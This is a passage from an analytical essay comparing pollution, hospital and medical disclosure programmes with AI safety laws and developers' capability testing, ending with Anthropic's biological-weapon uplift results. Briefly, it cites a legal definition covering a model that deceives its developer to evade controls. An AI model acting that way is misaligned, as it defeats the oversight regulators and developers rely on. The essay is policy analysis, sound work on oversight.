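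Hospitals were randomly assigned to receive a private report or no report, so the test of private knowledge is the stronger part of the study's design, although its results conflict. The 24 hospitals in the public report were selected by location. They were similar to the others in size and performance, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But only 5% of them had started with better-than-expected maternity scores, compared with 21% and 26% in the other groups, so they may have had more room to improve.

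The Alliance, which published the public report, also paid all the hospitals in it for treating its members' employees, and it may already have been pressing them to improve. The hospitals may have been responding partly to a large customer, so a campaign group that published the same figures might have achieved less.

The private reports also contained less information about how other hospitals had performed, so peer comparison may explain some of the difference between the groups. The researchers narrowed this gap in information before the survey in May 2002 by sending the public report to all the hospitals that had not yet received it. Those hospitals could use it for comparison during most of the two-year follow-up.

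Patients did not move away from the hospitals with low ratings. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays among people insured through the Alliance, from a year before publication to a year after, and found no significant change in any hospital's share. Changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too, because more than 85% of local doctors worked in groups tied to a single hospital.

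The hospitals had expected this, and told the researchers that the report would affect their public image but not their market share. They were also right about their image. Two years later, people who had come across the report were still better than others at naming the good and bad hospitals. Almost half of them had talked about it with someone, but only 10% had used it to choose or recommend a hospital.

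### Private feedback to doctors

Medicine has far more evidence on private feedback than pollution control does. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often doctors or other health professionals follow good practice and then shows them the results. Patients and the public usually don't see the results, so this is another test close to M.

*Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials found in a search up to June 2020. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, which would, for example, raise the share of a clinic's patients getting the recommended drug from 60% to 62.7%. The middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials and allowed for trials that reported several outcomes, the average improvement was 6.2 points (95%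 confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

So private figures do change what people do, though usually not by much. The design of the feedback makes a difference. It worked better when it:

- described one person's practice, not a whole team's
- compared that person with the top performers or a set standard (comparing them with the average of all their peers had no clear benefit)
- came from a respected colleague
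- included a plan for what to change

Professionals who started further below the standard also improved more. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. Perhaps researchers repeat feedback when the problem is hard to fix.

A bare yearly total like those the TRI requires has almost none of these features. Given this evidence, Tomar's failure to find a measurement effect may reflect the form of the greenhouse gas reports as much as the effects of measuring in general.

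Companies would probably respond less than doctors do to the same kind of feedback, unless it revealed a way to save money. A doctor can usually prescribe a different drug tomorrow at no personal cost, while a plant manager may need $60,000 for a recovery unit. Doctors also belong to a profession that expects them to meet its standards. In addition, many of the trials combined feedback with training or reminders, so the feedback alone may not explain the whole effect.

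### Mines whose records were already public

A study can also hold measurement constant and change only how visible the figures are. The American government was already publishing the safety records of individual mines when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, in 2010. The act made companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, include their mines' safety records in those reports, but it didn't require anyone to measure anything new.

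*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Injuries and safety citations both fell by more than a tenth at the mines the new rule covered.

M and R cannot explain this result, because the duties to measure and report had not changed. P in its strict sense cannot explain it either, because the records were public before and after. Investors may have paid more attention once the records appeared in a document they already read. But chief executives also have to certify their companies' financial reports, so the rule may have brought a mine's record to the attention of someone senior who had never looked at the government's website. If so, changing how a company published its figures also changed who inside the company knew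 about them.

The best form of publication may depend on the reader. Tomar points out that detailed figures for each boiler or furnace help plant managers compare themselves with competitors, but investors find it hard to add them up into a company total. The mine-safety rule put a summary where investors would see it.

### What the studies imply for each step

M is probably small when the firm already roughly knows the figure, and when nobody compares the figure with a standard or connects it to a particular person. The greenhouse gas programme met all of these conditions. Feedback to doctors avoids most of them and typically produces an improvement of a few percentage points. The private reports in Wisconsin accounted for either none of the improvement or nearly half of it, depending on the analysis. None of these studies examines a firm that discovers a serious hazard it had never suspected,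 the case in which a measurement effect should be largest.

No study isolates the effect of reporting privately to a regulator (R). Tomar's measuring phase combines R with the effect of measuring (M). Together they produced no detectable fall in emissions, so R was probably small too. But when Tomar wrote, the EPA had never taken enforcement action under the programme and wanted the data mainly to inform future rules. A regulator that acts on private reports could have much more influence, as the results for refineries in states with reduction targets suggest.

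The evidence for P is the strongest, but it matters which part of P changes firms' behavior. If plants mainly learn from their competitors, a regulator that holds everyone's figures could send each firm a confidential comparison with the best performers, as the more successful trials with doctors did. If firms mainly fear for their reputation or expect new laws, the people whose reactions worry them must be able to see the figures. Tomar finds signs of both but cannot say how much each contributed.

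If U means customers or investors taking their money elsewhere, it was close to zero in both direct tests. Firms changed anyway, but they still had an audience of senators who could have written a law and people in Madison who remembered which hospitals had done badly. These studies do not include a case where nobody could understand the published figures or use them against the firm. Publication might achieve much less in such a case.

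## Requiring firms to plan as well as measure

A manager who knows how much a plant wastes may still not know why, or what to do about it. A 1986 congressional study of hazardous waste found that most managers did "not know how to start" reducing it. Some laws therefore add a duty to plan. The firm must trace where a hazard arises, list ways to reduce it and adopt a plan, but the government does not set the result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach and contrasted it with rules that prescribe equipment and rules that limit the harm itself. They count a disclosure mandate as an "elementary" form of management-based regulation if its purpose is the measurement effect, making managers more aware of the harm they cause.

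They expect the approach to be most useful where firms differ too much for one equipment rule to suit them all and where the regulator cannot easily measure the harm. Those conditions also make it hard for the regulator to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### What Massachusetts and New Jersey require

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, when it was running out of places to put hazardous waste. An early draft would have let the state ban chemicals, but industry and environmental groups settled on planning instead, as Nash (2012) recounts in *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*. The act covers plants with at least ten full-time employees that operate in certain industries and use large quantities of a listed chemical.

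Each year these plants report how much of each chemical they make or use, how much becomes waste, how much leaves in products, and where in the plant they use it. Suppose a plant buys 100 tonnes of a solvent. 75 tonnes leave in its products, 20 tonnes become waste, and 5 tonnes evaporate. A manager who looks only at releases sees the 5 tonnes. The full report shows that the plant wastes a quarter of the solvent it buys. If 22 of those 25 tonnes come from one cleaning tank, the report also shows where to start cutting waste.

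The plant must also write a plan and update it every two years. Managers have to explain why they use each chemical, consider options such as a substitute, a redesigned product or better maintenance, and justify their decisions. They may reject every option, and they don't have to carry out the ones they choose. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan meets the state's criteria, which include a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find and evaluate options. The state publishes data on chemical use, but the plan stays confidential.

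New Jersey's Pollution Prevention Act of 1991 is similar. Plants track each chemical from arrival until it leaves in a product or as waste. This tracking, called materials accounting, resembles the mass balance that Congress chose not to require for the TRI. The plan stays at the plant and the state receives a summary. The company's own officials certify the plan, so New Jersey has no equivalent of the Massachusetts planner.

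The EPA later tried to add materials accounting to the TRI. Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, mentions fears that competitors would use disclosed data for corporate spying, but considers the protection of business secrets a largely solvable problem. A state can also avoid much of this problem by letting firms keep the most revealing details, as Massachusetts does with its plans.

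### Why a law might leave the plan optional

It may seem odd to make a firm write a plan and then let it ignore the plan. Coglianese and Lazer explain when this could work. Imagine a firm that has a 10% chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million, and a 90% chance of finding nothing useful. The expected saving is:

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

If finding out whether the $1 million saving exists would take a study costing $150,000, the firm won't do it. When a law requires the study, the firm has to spend the $150,000 anyway, and if it finds the saving, it will act on it without further orders.

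The law still costs these firms money overall. If 100 of them spend $150,000 each, the total is $15 million. The ten that find savings recover $10 million between them, which leaves a net cost of $5 million for whatever pollution the firms prevent.

Now suppose that the regulator can force firms to carry out what they find. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a change that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected return becomes:

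0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm would now avoid the study even if it were free. A duty to disclose without a duty to measure creates the same problem, because the firm gains by not finding out. If the law also requires the study, the firm has a reason to leave the $2 million option out of its plan. Letting firms ignore their plans removes that reason. Keeping the plans confidential probably helps too, because a list of safer options that a company rejected would be useful to anyone suing it.

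What the law needs to require therefore depends on two things:

| Does the study look worth its cost in advance? | Do its recommendations pay for themselves? | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | A plan |
| Yes | No | Action on the plan |
| No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts law is designed for the second row. Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is probably the most common. If they are right, a duty to plan would leave many hazards unaddressed.

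Some firms in Massachusetts found savings. Acushnet, a manufacturer, once spent $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, to clean oil from metal rings. It switched to a water-based cleaner that was cheaper and worked just as well. The company was already committed to environmental planning when the act passed, but *Chemical Reaction*, an article in CommonWealth Beacon, quotes its environmental director as saying that the law "took us to the next level". In a survey of plants covered by the act, about 80% had carried out at least some of the projects they identified while planning, though they might have done some of these projects without the act.

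### Comparing states with and without planning laws

Massachusetts credits the act with helping to cut toxic chemical use by 41% and toxic emissions by 87% between 1990 and 1999. But other New England states without comparable laws also cut emissions by more than the national average. Nash reports further declines from 2000 to 2009, including a 56% fall in on-site releases after adjusting for production, but notes that the state had not checked whether plants elsewhere did equally well.

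*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) makes this kind of comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. It examined how many pounds of toxic chemicals each plant released, whether it took steps to reduce waste at the source, and how many chemicals it reported to the TRI.

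The comparison is between changes, not levels. Suppose that the average plant in the planning states cut its releases from 180,000 pounds to 80,000, while the average plant elsewhere went from 170,000 to 130,000. The extra reduction in the planning states is:

(180,000 − 80,000) − (170,000 − 130,000) = 60,000 pounds

Those starting and finishing figures are invented, but they give an answer close to the real one. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, plants under planning laws reduced their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. They were also more likely to reduce waste at its source.

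This is a large effect. The TRI's 1988 total averages roughly 180,000 pounds for each of some 19,000 plants, so 60,000 pounds is about a third of an average plant's releases that year. But a few enormous plants raise that average, and many plants released less than 60,000 pounds to begin with, so the big polluters must account for much of the difference.

A second study supports the direction of the result but suggests a smaller effect. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution prevention programmes cut annual releases by 11 to 15%. Because the study covers such a long period, its estimate is less likely to reflect only easy early improvements. But the estimate is an average, so the effect could still have faded over time, as one would expect if plants found most of their savings in the first plan or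 two.

### Why this is better evidence about change inside firms

Bennear's comparison controls for many of the causes of the national fall in TRI releases, because plants in all 50 states were already measuring their releases, reporting them to the EPA and seeing them published. Neighbours, investors and journalists could read the same kind of figures in every state, and federal air pollution law applied nationwide. The main difference in the planning states was that plants also had to study the causes of their releases and consider what to do about them.

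The result also helps explain the weak measurement effects in the greenhouse gas programme and the Wisconsin hospitals. Knowing a total may not help a manager much without a list of remedies. Feedback to doctors in the medical trials also worked better when it came with a plan.

But the comparison doesn't completely isolate planning. Massachusetts also charges the plants it covers a fee, which pays for free technical advice and training, and it publishes figures on chemical use that plants in most states don't have to report. In Bennear's theory, planning can change decisions inside the plant and can also lead the plant and the regulator to share information. The 60,000 pounds is therefore the combined effect of planning and these other measures, and part of that effect involves people outside the plant.

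The 14 states also chose to pass these laws. Comparing changes accounts for permanent differences between states, such as having more chemical plants, but not for differences that grow over time. A state where voters were becoming more concerned about pollution might have both passed a planning law and become stricter about permits. The good record of New England states without planning laws suggests that something like this happened in at least one region.

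Reporting thresholds could be a more serious problem, and may explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller 2004) reports that ranking plants by their reported releases puts a plant in the wrong quarter of the ranking 45% of the time if one ignores how plants behave near the thresholds. The distortion would bias comparisons between states if it were more common in some than in others. Massachusetts plants have more reason to drop below a threshold than plants in states without a planning law, because they escape the planning duty as well as the federal form. Some of the apparent benefit of planning could therefore come from plants that used slightly less of a chemical and disappeared from the data.

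Planning may also change how well plants estimate their releases. An engineer who traces a chemical through the plant may find leaks that the old estimate missed. Reported releases would then rise, making planning look less effective than it is. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* similarly points out that when a programme helps regulators monitor pollution, reported releases can rise or fall, depending on how well the regulators can verify the reports.

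In Bui's study of refineries, state programmes without a reduction target seemed to make no difference, which is harder to reconcile with Bennear's results. But refineries already employ many engineers who track materials closely, so they may learn less from a planning law than a small metal finisher would. Bui also grouped together several kinds of programme, some of which did not involve planning.

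### When plans become paperwork

The main objection to planning laws is that a firm can satisfy them with paperwork alone. Managers who don't want to change can copy a template, reject each option as too expensive and file the plan. Coglianese and Nash warn that firms without changed attitudes or adequate incentives may "simply go through the motions".

The clearest evidence comes from food safety. In the late 1990s, American meat plants had to start identifying the points where contamination could enter their product, setting limits for each and acting when they exceeded them. The US Department of Agriculture has inspectors at every plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. Of these, 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. The inspectors on site could see whether a plant was following its plan but could not judge whether the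 plan was good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find, especially if it is expensive to fix. Yet regulators ask firms to plan because firms can spot such hazards.

Salmonella in meat was about 10 to 60% less common after the rules took effect, depending on the product. Even incomplete plans may have helped, but the improvement doesn't show that planning alone would have worked. The department had also set limits on salmonella, and meat plants, unlike plants in Massachusetts, had to carry out their plans.

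Results elsewhere vary. One study presented at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe surveyed 3,200 manufacturing plants, some of which had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer demanded it. Managers of those plants reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers of plants without a system, but the two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. Another study, of a voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers, found that many of the participants' improvements predated the programme. Several people at the conference doubted that planning could produce the largest improvements, which usually need heavy investment.

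Planning is also likely to achieve little when the product itself is the hazard. A bearing maker can replace its degreaser and still sell bearings, but a carbon nanotube maker can't phase out its own product. Nash considered extending the Massachusetts act to such materials and concluded that planning "could be an empty exercise" for these firms. AI developers' safety frameworks may also turn out to be empty exercises.

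### Whether planners and repeated reviews help

Massachusetts guards against empty plans by requiring a certified planner to sign each plan and the plant to update it every two years. A planner who has seen many plants may know of a substitute that the manager has never heard of, and has a professional reason not to sign a careless plan. Updates give a plant another chance to find improvements when technology or prices change. An update may also come due when the plant is about to replace equipment anyway. Coglianese and Nash report the view that the most substantial effects may not appear until a company designs a new product or process, which could be years after the first plan.

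Private certification creates a conflict of interest because firms choose and pay the people who check them. A planner who rejects too many plans may lose clients, so the state has to supervise the planners as well as the plants. The planner also certifies only that the plant made a reasonable effort to look for options, not that it chose a good one.

Campbell and Levenstein interviewed Massachusetts planners for *Low Hanging Fruit* and concluded that planning had led to only limited change. Planners have reason to believe in their work, so this is fairly strong evidence against relying on them. It need not contradict Bennear, since modest changes can save a plant many pounds of solvent. In a 2008 survey, 55% of managers said that their toxics reduction projects had increased management's attention to environmental practices, but 62% had trouble finding alternatives that would work technically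 for both the plant and its customers. A good planner can help find alternatives but can't make a plant adopt one that costs more.

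## What AI laws require developers to measure, report and publish

State laws in California, New York and Illinois make frontier AI developers follow their own safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which test results trigger which safeguards. But the laws largely let developers decide what to measure. By contrast, the Massachusetts planning law makes plants track their chemicals closely but lets them ignore the plans they write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through safety frameworks.

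A developer can learn only from tests it runs, so the measurement effect depends on whether the law requires any. One way to find out is to ask whether a developer would break the law by running weak tests and describing them honestly. Five sets of rules give different answers:

| Law | Duty to test | Duty to plan | Reports to government | Publication | Independent audit | Weak tests, honestly described |
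|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | None | None | Results of relevant tests | None | None | Legal |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the framework promises | Yes | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | None | Legal if the framework promised no more |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | As in California, but faster for incidents | As in California | None | As in California |
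| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Yes, from 2028 | As in New York | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Yearly, from 2028 | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the 2025 Code of Practice | State-of-the-art evaluation | Yes, under the Code | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | Summaries, where needed | No yearly audit, but the Code usually calls for outside evaluators | Can break the law |

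### The 2023 order: reports without required tests

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to give the federal government information about them, including the results of relevant safety tests. It did not require a minimum amount of testing, so a developer would have violated the order by hiding a bad result but not by failing to look for one. Chemical manufacturers were in much the same position under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

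The order also directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to write testing guidance, which might eventually have become a minimum standard. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### California and New York: a binding plan with no minimum test

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. California State Assembly staff described its successor, SB 53, as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer falls outside the law. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

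A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses whether a model has crossed them, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

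The law does not require developers to run any particular test or specify how much effort their testers must make. Suppose three developers each spend a week testing a new model with a virology quiz. Developer A had promised in its framework to do three months of work with expert biologists. Developer B had promised only the quiz, and describes it accurately in its published summary. Developer C has the same framework as B but tells the public that it tested the model exhaustively.

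A broke the law by not following its own framework, and C broke it by making a misleading statement. B probably complied, but it knows as little about what its models can do as A and C know about theirs.

B still faces some legal risk. The state could argue that such a thin framework does not describe how to assess whether a model is dangerous. B could also get into trouble if it claimed, based on the quiz, that its model posed little catastrophic risk. The law excuses a false or misleading statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, and a week's quiz may not be a reasonable basis for that claim. But B can reduce this risk by making a weaker claim, even if it does no more testing.

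Developer A could also have changed its promise. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. A could apparently cut its promised testing from three months to one week, start using the new rule, and tell the public a few weeks later. Having to publish a justification may deter some changes, but the law doesn't require a good one.

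Coglianese and Lazer's argument about binding plans implies that a developer has an incentive to promise as little testing as possible. Publication gives it a reason to promise more, because anyone can compare a thin framework with a competitor's more thorough one. Massachusetts could leave its plans optional because a plant had to measure its chemicals whatever the plan contained, whereas in California most of the duty to measure comes from the plan.

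A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The term covers death, injury or other harm that has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A test result that reveals a dangerous ability does not count as an incident, so the developer has no separate duty to report it immediately. The result should appear in a public summary if the developer releases the model, or in a confidential summary if the developer uses it only internally.

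Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the legislature made New York's law very similar to SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires a framework that describes "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. B's framework might be too vague to meet that requirement, but B could fix that by describing its quiz at greater length. New York's regulator may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. That power could make developers reveal more about their tests, but it does not clearly let the regulator decide which tests they run.

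In both states, the penalty clause for these duties names only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for a smaller company that fails to do so.

### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois followed the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and added a yearly independent audit. The state's House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

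The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor has access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and risk summaries, describes any material deviations, and recommends ways to improve compliance.

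An auditor would probably catch Developer A, which promised three months of testing and did a week. This helps because an outsider reading A's published summary might not notice what was missing. But Developer B would pass if its framework met the law's requirements, because the auditor does not have to judge whether B's tests were good enough to find a dangerous ability. Massachusetts planners go further and judge how hard a plant looked for options.

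The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. This assessment may matter more for the measurement effect than checking documents does, because a developer can run excellent tests and still learn nothing useful from them if only a junior researcher sees the results.

To keep auditors independent, the act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

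### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires evaluation. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

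Developer B could therefore break European law even if it described its quiz perfectly. However, regulators would have to show that the quiz fell short of the state of the art, which can change in a few months. No records show what a model can do in the way that purchase records show what a plant bought, so a regulator may need to run better tests itself to prove that the developer's were weak.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, makes the duty more specific. Developers that sign it agree to test thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating a model, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. They send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a framework and a report on each model that explains their conclusions about its risks. They publish summaries only where these would help others to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, but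 developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

The EU thus imposes the strongest duty to measure, but a weaker duty to publish than the American states do. If firms change mainly because their data are published, as the greenhouse gas study suggests, the European rules could produce better tests but change developers' conduct less than one might expect. But the AI Office has powers that the EPA did not use in the greenhouse gas programme.

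### Reports that only a regulator sees

AI laws create something close to a permanent group of firms that report privately, which researchers never had with the TRI. In the four-step scheme, a confidential report to a regulator stops before publication, so any effect must come from measurement (M) or the regulator (R).

In California, a large AI developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. The legislature reasoned that releasing the information could threaten public safety.

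R is probably small in this case. The office can read a summary, but SB 53 does not let it order a safeguard or stop a company from using a model. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer fails to send the summary or ignores its own framework, but not simply because the summary describes a serious danger. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised yearly reports on critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require them to cover these assessments.

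New York's regulator has somewhat more influence. Developers need its agreement to submit summaries on any schedule other than every three months, and it may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share such reports securely between states. More officials would then see the reports, and some of them might have other ways to put pressure on a developer, but the public still would not have access.

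The European AI Office can do much more with a private report. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In Bui's study of refineries, state officials seemed to make a difference when they set numerical targets, and the AI Office might have a similar effect if it ordered specific safeguards. That effect would not come from a disclosure mandate alone, because the regulator would also be limiting the hazard.

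M could be larger here than it was for greenhouse gases. A framework must connect test results to decisions about release and internal use, whereas the greenhouse gas reports gave managers figures with no instructions. SB 53 also requires large developers to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and to share those concerns at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the complaint accuses. The law therefore gives researchers a way to report an alarming result to the people who run the company, even if their immediate manager would prefer to ignore it.

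The same companies also publish frameworks and summaries about the models they release, which makes M hard to observe. A developer may test an internal model carefully because it expects to release the model later and publish the results. A model that the developer never intended to release would be the clearest case, but outsiders would rarely know it existed.

### Enforcement so far

The European duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that first year, the AI Office held private discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission has said it will continue and perhaps intensify these discussions, which it calls "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

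The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is:

€10 billion × 0.03 = €300 million

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law counts as a large developer, although a developer could face several penalties at once. A developer that cared only about fines would take the European rules much more seriously than California's.

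The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A shortage of experts would make a rule requiring state-of-the-art testing especially hard to enforce, because someone has to judge whether each developer's tests meet that standard. The Commission's proposal to delay other parts of the AI Act does not directly affect the office's powers.

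California's law has applied since January 2026, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under it. New York is still preparing to enforce its act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's Attorney General created a unit to enforce the act, and developers can now register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

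Registration mainly gives the state a company's ownership and contact details. A large developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. One that breaks the main rules on frameworks and reports faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers also share the cost of running the office, so its staffing need not depend entirely on the state budget.

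Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, and Latham & Watkins notes that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them. The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements don't start until 2028. The delay matters less for frameworks than for audits, because companies covered by SB 53 already have to publish a framework in California.

All this makes it hard to know whether the laws have changed anything. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, concluded that it was too early to judge their effects. That view is still reasonable, because by December 2026 the EU had held its enforcement powers for only four months and two of the three state laws had not taken effect.

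### Federal proposals and a voluntary agreement

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but members have put forward three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. All three go beyond disclosure, because a developer could test a model, report the results honestly and still be barred from releasing it. None would override stronger state laws.

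The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both it and the MONITOR Act rely on independent organisations to check models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

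The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make the biggest change to who does the measuring. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Developer B's quiz would matter much less, because the government would not have to rely on it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting development would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

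A voluntary agreement may bring in outside auditors sooner. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Monitoring safety sounds broader than the Illinois audit, which covers compliance with the company's own framework and the law's other paperwork. But a company would not break any law by hiring a weak auditor under the accord, or none at all.

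## What AI developers have done when tests found dangerous capabilities

Leading AI developers were testing their models for dangerous capabilities before any of these laws applied. Their responses to the results are the most direct evidence on whether measurement changes how an AI company behaves, although most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Worrying results have led them to add safeguards, pause work and restrict who can use a model. But companies have also released models despite worrying results, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause as its models became more capable.

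### How a result reaches a decision

In the solvent example, the new figure had to reach someone who could approve $60,000. An AI developer's safety framework is supposed to settle in advance who receives test results and has the authority to act on them. Anthropic describes its procedure in the system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Specialists in each hazard write up the test results, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about what the results imply for the company's risks.

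Few developers describe having an executive in charge of risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for this role was 0%. Only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail, and seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. The scores cover what companies wrote down, so some may have good arrangements they haven't described.

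Most of Anthropic's tests are designed to show that a model is safely below a capability threshold. Showing that a model is above one is much harder, because it usually takes trials with human participants. A worrying result therefore tends to mean only that the company can't rule out a danger, and it has to decide what to do while it is still unsure.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under its existing safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2, and the more capable Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3. The main worry was that Opus 4 might significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon.

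In one test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, people who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4's "uplift" was therefore about 2.5 (63 divided by 25). Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

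| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial (uplift) | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules out the need for Level 3; above 0.8 indicates it | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
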